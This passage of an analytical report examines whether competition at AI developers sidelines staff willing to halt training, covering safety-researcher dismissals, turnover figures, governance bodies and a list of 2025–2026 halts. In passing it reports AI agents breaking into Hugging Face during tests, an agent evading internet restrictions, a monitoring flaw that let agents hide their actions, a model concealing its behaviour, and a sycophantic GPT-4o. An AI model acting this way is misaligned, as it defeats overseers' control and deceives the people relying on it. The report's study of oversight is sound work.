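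Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three OpenAI bodies that oversee or advise on safety. They denied being The Information's source, and said that they had followed the working norms of the time and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

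OpenAI answered the next day with a public statement and an internal memo (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The statement referred to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but didn't describe it. OpenAI's research leaders said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith (Financial Express).

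Neither side has published conclusive evidence. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and Greenblatt denies passing anything confidential to The Information. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says he thinks the reasons given were weak and inconsistent, and probably pretexts. All three researchers had recently criticised the pace or direction of AI development in public. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that it let him say so.

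Different reasons for the dismissals do not prove a pretext, though, because one investigation can uncover different breaches by different people, and employers often avoid discussing individual cases. The researchers' account would be much stronger if any of the other employees the investigators interviewed had used Signal in the same way, had never criticised the company, and had kept their jobs.

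Even OpenAI's account implies that competition played a part in the dismissals, because a leaked design harms a company mainly if rivals can copy it. Enforcing this kind of secrecy could gradually remove the safety staff who work most closely with outsiders, even if no executive intends to remove people who might support a halt.

Of the three, Wang was probably closest to having the authority to halt training. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, documentation that the company had proposed in September as a condition for continuing frontier training runs. There is no public evidence that Wang ever stopped a run, and OpenAI still describes safety cases as part of its process.

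The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. It has not done so so far, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised employee-like access, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these are short pilots in which the assessors cannot use the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. All three researchers consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

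On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. That exchange is better evidence of competitive pressure than anything public about the dismissals, but it doesn't show what happened to the two employees.

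### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson left OpenAI in the same week, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)) and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI sprinted "from one launch to the next" and failed to take the care he thought necessary.

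Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes regular failures inevitable and that they grow as models become more capable. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

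He was more explicit than most about stopping. He wrote that before anyone builds systems much more capable than today's, researchers need new science to make sure models choose safely when nobody is watching (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Taken literally, this would mean a long halt to training stronger models. He had worked on the documents that accompany launches, but the accounts of his resignation don't mention him trying to delay a launch.

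OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, days before Robinson's essay appeared. Robinson resigned over a culture of confidence that he said produces too many emergencies, not over a refusal to halt that model. When he left, OpenAI was, for the moment, halting more than it had before. The company's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had left earlier in the year.

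### Comparing safety staff with everyone else

Departures point to selection only if safety staff leave faster than their colleagues, so testing the claim requires knowing how many safety staff there were at the start and how quickly other staff left.

Kokotajlo gave one of the few estimates of a safety group's original size. In August 2024 he estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained after several months of departures, a loss of 47%. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's staff were still there two years after they joined, which implies that about 18% left each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, whereas the safety group lost about 14 in less time by Kokotajlo's estimate.

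This is the best quantitative evidence that safety staff left OpenAI unusually fast, but it has several weaknesses. Kokotajlo, who had himself resigned, decided who belonged in the group. A small team whose two leaders resign may also collapse for reasons unrelated to caution, so a fair comparison would use other small teams that lost their leaders. The SignalFire figure covers a different period and averages all kinds of jobs. Safety staff who joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on the same problems may not appear in Kokotajlo's count.

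Transformer tracked a group identified before any of its members had left: the contributors to a December 2023 OpenAI post about grants for Superalignment research. It excluded communications and administrative staff and found that seven of the remaining ten had left by May 2024, an extremely high loss for five months. But the ten included the heads of nonprofit strategy and social impact, who may have had little to do with AGI safety, and the group is far too small to support a general conclusion.

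A better list would name people who had supported an actual halt. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released the model in stages over the following months. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever signed the announcement, and all seven had left OpenAI by the end of 2024.

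However, many people leave a young company over almost six years. If 18% of staff leave each year, about 30% remain after six years, so about two of the seven would be expected to stay. Even with no selection, there would be about a one in twelve chance that all seven had left, and a higher chance if people leave together, as both Amodeis and Clark did. Radford is also known for research that made models more capable. The list is consistent with the claim, but ordinary turnover explains it almost as well.

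Turnover among other senior staff was high too. The group that left OpenAI to start Thinking Machines Lab included several people who had worked on making GPT-4o more capable. According to Fletcher and Khan, its members had stayed at OpenAI for three to four years on average and Anthropic's founders for two to four, so the two groups' tenures look similar.

The difference may lie in who returns. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan argue that commercially minded people tend to stay at OpenAI or return, while those who care most about safety go to Anthropic or to new companies. Two groups could leave at the same rate and still hold different shares of authority later if only one returns. But Fletcher and Khan mapped about 60 prominent people and did not calculate rates of departure or return for either group.

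The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 appeal for tools to slow AI development would make a larger sample. They are about 9% of OpenAI's 4,500 staff, close to Wang's guess of 8–10% across all the frontier developers. If enough of them signed publicly, someone could check in July 2027 how many still work at OpenAI and compare them with non-signers of the same rank and length of service. Wang signed and was dismissed within three months, but one dismissal among 394 signatories is almost no evidence about the rest.

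### Departures that make the news

Journalists report a safety researcher's resignation far more often than a salesperson's. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and 900 others, and 15% of each group leaves in a year, so that 15 safety staff and 135 others leave. If newspapers cover ten of the 15 and five of the 135, safety staff make up two thirds of the reported departures, although they are a tenth of the company and leave at the same rate as everyone else.

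The people who leave also influence the coverage. Someone who quits for a better salary has no reason to write an essay about resigning. Robinson, who wrote one, hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. He admitted that opening the essay by announcing his resignation had become a cliché.

News reports also group together people who left for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Tech Brew reported her exit alongside Sharma's. She objected to what the company might do, under commercial pressure, with what users had confided in ChatGPT. A person can hold that objection without having a view on whether to halt a model.

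Other losses go unreported because of exit terms like OpenAI's or quiet reassignments like Meta's. Outsiders cannot calculate how much these errors offset one another.

### Moves between companies

Leike continued his work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, at Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had developed one of the main methods for training models on human feedback, also moved there in August 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines Lab. When people willing to halt AI systems, as Leike and Schulman may have been, leave OpenAI for posts of equal authority at other AI companies, the industry as a whole still has as many of them.

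Other staff made similar moves. SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, so safety researchers may have moved mainly because Anthropic was an attractive employer at the time. OpenAI also hired safety researchers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined, Wang came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni came from Apollo Research. A count of departures omits these hires, and OpenAI later dismissed all three.

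As with the sorting that Schneider described, gathering people willing to halt AI systems in a few companies makes the industry's average willingness depend more on which companies grow. Sutskever has far more control over Safe Superintelligence than he had over OpenAI, and the company has no customers to lose if it stops, because it intends to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything. But the Price equation weights each company by its size. Complete control of a company one hundredth the size of OpenAI would count the same as 1% of the authority at OpenAI, which is probably less than Sutskever had as its chief scientist and a board member.

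## Who has the formal power to order a halt, and how that has changed

Most of the people who left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over safety could recommend a halt but not order one. At the five developers compared here, the chief executive normally has that power. The companies differ in who can overrule the chief executive and who chooses the people who can.

| Company | Who can order a halt | Who appoints and removes them | Has anyone besides the chief executive used the power? |
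|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive; a committee of the foundation's board can block a release | The foundation's board chooses the committee and the company's directors, who choose the chief executive | Yes, the committee has formally asked for two delays |
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, to which an outside trust appoints some directors | No public case |
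| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive, or Google's above him, with advice from internal councils | Alphabet's board; Google's two founders hold just over half the votes | No public case |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes that elect it | No public case |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Musk, who controls SpaceX, xAI's owner since February 2026 | No public case |

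Investors and staff cannot vote out Zuckerberg or Musk. If either man wanted a halt, he would be far harder to remove than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, so the claim about selection hardly applies to him, though it does apply to everyone below him, who keep their posts only as long as he wants them there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence, which DeepMind's leaders had sought.

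Safety frameworks often don't make clear who decides whether to halt. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who has a veto. Only Anthropic described in any detail the role of a senior executive responsible for risk, which its co-founder Jared Kaplan took on in 2024. The scores cover only what the companies had published, so a company with a low score may still have good unpublished arrangements.

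### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up this committee in May 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, and Sam Altman was one of its first members. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities there, and they agreed not to object to the change in return for certain conditions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed version. Besides confirming that the foundation's board appoints and can remove the company's directors, it sets these terms:

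- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see what the directors see.
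- The foundation must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

On paper, the committee is in a stronger position than the directors were in November 2023. It can stop a release without dismissing anyone, and nobody can accuse a director who votes for a costly halt of neglecting the shareholders. But a director can also cite the mission to oppose a halt, by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

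The agreement explicitly covers halts to releases and gives the committee oversight of model development, but it doesn't mention stopping a training run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, not a release. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model is safe enough to advance "may be" reviewed by its internal advisory group and overseen by the committee, which doesn't promise a review every time.

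The committee's independence is also in doubt. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance, which partly rebuts Weissman's criticism. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI didn't answer questions about how it would protect the foundation's independence.

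The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They may therefore mostly approve what the company proposes, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. But the agreement entitles the foundation to use the company's employees and models for free, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement with the company about what is reasonable. It is not publicly known whether the committee has used this right.

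California's agreement also has no terms on replacing the committee's members. The foundation's board could replace a member willing to order a halt with a compliant one, and the committee's authority would look the same to the attorney general. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a duty to give advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not cover such a replacement.

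In September 2026, by contrast, the board appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method for training models on human feedback. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined both the foundation's board and the committee, which has the final say on releasing models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom. His appointment is evidence against the view that competition simply strips cautious people of authority at OpenAI, though he joined after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company needed to reassure the public.

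His appointment may also help OpenAI meet one of the conditions. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors, including Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. Christiano would be the second if he stays off the company's board. California asked for one "current" director besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count.

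### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust, announced in 2023, has up to five members, who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special class of share lets them appoint some of Anthropic's directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. Google and Amazon, which have both invested billions of dollars, have no votes.

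Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee but further from the decision. They can't block a model themselves, but they can appoint directors, who can instruct or replace the chief executive, who can order a halt. This would take time, and a release might be only days away. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the trust didn't work as intended, but shareholders angry about a halt could use it too.

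### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how a company can end up doing harm that most of its shareholders would rather avoid. They call this amoral drift. It happens when a buyer wants the company in order to run it more profitably and more harmfully. In a simplified version, a shareholder sells to the buyer if:

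n × d > p × λ × H

- n is the number of shares they own.
- d is the premium the buyer pays per share.
- p is the chance that this one person's decision determines whether the takeover succeeds.
- H is the harm to the public if it does.
- λ is how much the shareholder cares about a dollar of harm to other people, compared with a dollar of their own.

Suppose a shareholder owns 1,000 shares, a takeover bid offers a premium of $1 per share, and the takeover would cause $500 million of harm. Suppose also that the shareholder values preventing each dollar of harm at one cent. They would give up $5 million, if they had it, to prevent the harm. But if their decision has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of determining the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only $500 to them, so they sell and take the $1,000. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the takeover succeeds.

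Now suppose the shareholders vote on the takeover and the result binds them all. The premium and the harm then both depend on the outcome, so p appears on both sides and cancels out. The shareholder compares $1,000 with $5 million and votes against the takeover. This is why Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on such questions. In later work with Eleonora Broccardo, they conclude that voting can produce the socially best outcome if most investors care even slightly about the harm.

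*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not hold, because a company that needs money, computing power and scarce researchers depends on people who want it to make a profit, whatever its charter requires. The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, since OpenAI's directors gave way even though no one had bought the company.

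Shareholder votes would do little at OpenAI or Anthropic, where the largest outside investors don't elect the directors. OpenAI's 2025 agreement blocks the takeover route that Hart and Zingales had in mind. A buyer who acquired every ordinary share still couldn't appoint a director, and a change of control needs the foundation's written consent and 21 days' notice to California. But the foundation's board can choose to give up its special shares, so the protection depends on its directors. OpenAI also reportedly plans to list its shares by 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the foundation's and the committee's powers will continue after the listing.

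Drift can also move towards caution if the law makes harm expensive enough. That would reduce the premium d in the formula, because the buyer would have to pay for part of the damage. The AI companies' dependence on staff, which the Harvard note treats as a weakness, would also favour a halt if enough of the scarce researchers wanted one.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's second framework

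From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests often didn't show clearly whether a model had reached a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports.

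This is the clearest documentary evidence that competition weakened a duty to halt, because the new rule explicitly mentions competitors. Anthropic made the change while its business was growing fast, before it had suffered commercially. Nobody lost their position over it, and Dario Amodei could still order a pause. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for its new models. But other employees who wanted a halt could previously point to a written promise, and now they have to argue that Anthropic is far enough ahead to halt. One defense of the change is that a promise the company wouldn't have kept protects nobody. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless the company explains it.

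In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, while keeping its 2025 Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new document omits the duty to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level, makes outside testing optional and mostly covers released models. California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, and according to Not For Private Gain, that penalty applies to the newer, weaker document. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

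In September 2026 OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify safety cases for training. The framework would strengthen OpenAI's rules for that stage, which the committee's explicit power to halt releases doesn't cover.

### The July 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work included tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI told staff that he was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became Vice-President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

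The announcement came days before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, so it wasn't a response to that. Nothing published shows that Heidecke had tried to stop a model or that he left over a disagreement.

People could reasonably disagree about the reorganisation's effect. Someone who runs both research and safety has to meet research targets, and a safety team that reports to her may find it harder to raise an objection with her superiors. But a separate safety team can easily learn of a training run too late to influence it, and a leader with authority over both could stop a run herself. The reorganisation did not remove any written right to halt, because the safety teams had only made recommendations before.

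Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI closed its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had not disbanded the team, and that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

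According to both accounts, senior people now handle these risks by subject, and The Next Web wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Whether this counts as closing the team matters less than whether anybody still compares the risks across subjects. A model that falls just short of the threshold in each area could be more dangerous than its individual scores suggest, and somebody who sees only one score has little reason to ask for a halt.

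### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

Outside evaluators could in principle make a halt easier to justify, because they can't lose a promotion for reporting bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which prompted Altman to promise evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material,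 and the evaluators couldn't disclose that material independently.

OpenAI's November agreements with its four outside assessors are more open in some ways. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

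The strictest limits concern what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety review to meet a launch date. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said outside researchers need to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects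 to deepen the arrangements. Companies also have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who learns a training method could take it to a rival.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal between President Trump and six technology companies. As announced, the agreements give evaluators access to models and data but no say in whether a training run continues or a model is released. None of the agreements has evaluators check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. How much the evaluators influence a halt will depend on whether the committee reads their reports in time and acts on them.

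### Whistleblower law and California's lawsuit

Employees who can't safely talk to an evaluator may still be able to report concerns to the state. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger doesn't have to involve a broken law, which addresses one of the main complaints in the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and regularly tell their directors what comes through it.

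The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may fall outside it. It applies to reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The law would therefore probably not have settled the dispute over the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

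The EU's general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since late 2025. The protection is less useful to someone worried about a model that complies with every rule, because it is tied to breaches.

These laws protect the jobs of employees willing to halt a model but give them no power over it. The laws could still slow selection within firms if they make dismissals more expensive, but they can do little for someone who is passed over for promotion or moved to dull work, because the reason is hard to prove.

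A court could order a company to change its conduct. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the same office had announced that it had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After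 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### A comparison of four companies

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) tries to show that competition weakens oversight across the industry. Frimpong defines ethics suppression as a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions, which is close to having formal authority without real authority. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft on their oversight structures, whether those structures could influence decisions, how much competitive pressure there was, whether staff could escalate concerns, and the outcome.

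Frimpong found that all four companies had visible principles, committees and review processes, but that these were mostly advisory and rarely changed major decisions when pressure was high. Frimpong attributes this to short deadlines, responsibility spread over many departments and the priority given to launches, and found no company that openly rejected ethics. This is consistent with the written rules on who decides.

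This is weak evidence that competition is the cause. One person coded all the documents, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have coded them the same way. The documents were all public, and Frimpong acknowledges that they don't reveal internal decisions. If a committee quietly stopped a launch, the documents probably wouldn't mention it.

The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong included only companies that faced strong competition and had a documented controversy over governance or ethics, so finding trouble at all four is little evidence of how common it is. The sample also has no company under weak competition to compare them with. Microsoft comes closest to a useful contrast, because Frimpong found less visible conflict there than at Google or OpenAI. But he still counts Microsoft as an example of the risk because it faces the same pressures, which assumes the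 relationship the study was meant to find.

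## The halts of 2025 and 2026: who ordered them and what followed

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced at least nine halts. These are the strongest evidence against the claim that competition takes authority away from people willing to halt AI systems. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg had the formal power to order or prevent the halts, and all three still ran their companies in November 2026. The companies mostly attributed the halts to the company as a whole, so outsiders seldom know who first argued for a halt or who opposed it.

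| Halt | Company | How long | What continued or came out meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn, April 2025 | OpenAI | Permanent | The previous version of GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | Partly undone within days | GPT-5 |
| Mythos held back, February 2026 | Anthropic | About four months | Older Claude models |
| Reinforcement learning paused, August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, then the release of GPT-6 Astra |
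| Riskier training environments paused, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Several weeks | Other training |
| Muse model delayed, 2026 | Meta | Unclear | Other Meta models |
| Training, evaluation and tool use paused, September 2026 | OpenAI | Probably less than two months | Products already on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | OpenAI | Permanent | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
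| Start of pre-training delayed, November 2026 | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In May it admitted that before the launch some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the update. It promised that such doubts could block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

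Altman kept his job after the withdrawal, but this is weak evidence against selection, because OpenAI could return to the previous version and so lost little. The company's promise to give testers' doubts more weight is more relevant, though it came only after events had publicly proved the testers right.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It did so mainly to simplify the product, and safety was at most a secondary reason, though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* lists less sycophancy (flattery of the user) among the new model's improvements. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and objected, and a day later Altman said that paying subscribers could have it back. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, when by its own count about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

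Users' complaints got this withdrawal reversed even faster than OpenAI's staff and investors had got Altman's dismissal reversed. A company that switched off a popular model for safety reasons would probably face the same complaints and might have no replacement to offer.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

When OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, some of the work had already resumed, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Altman said the pause would delay later models but not the ones due out soon. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, having said that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cyber capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic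 courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

OpenAI paused alone. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also introduced monitoring that would continue after the pause and was meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that this would add about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

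The timing was bad for Altman. Yicai relayed reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic reported second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Investors who wanted a faster chief executive could have used these figures to argue for replacing Altman, but he kept his post.

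Some of the sceptics Yicai quotes suspected that AI companies could use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because customers were using Astra so heavily. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run if it can use the same chips to serve customers.

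The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India reported that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on securing its systems (Business Today).

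Altman and Brockman later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so at least part of the pause had probably ended within eight weeks.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, shortly before its annual developer conference. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. A less reliable source, Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI и Anthropic опасаются выпускать новые модели ИИ из-за их неконтролируемости* (2026), adds that the model often hid what it was doing.

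According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI acted on concerns that its researchers had raised. If so, people without the formal power to order a halt had real authority over the company's next flagship product, although under the selection claim they should be losing that authority. Three days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. It is unknown whether any of them had objected to GPT-6.1 Astra.

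The commercial damage was limited. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship model. According to Exame, OpenAI described its decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. That is consistent with the researchers having won the argument, but they won only a delay. The experiments on failing products suggest that people accept a delay much more easily than giving up a project.

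### Anthropic's halts

In October 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes this as a defensive claim made long after the fact. The delay was still the longest halt of the period. It began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause when its safeguards fall behind.

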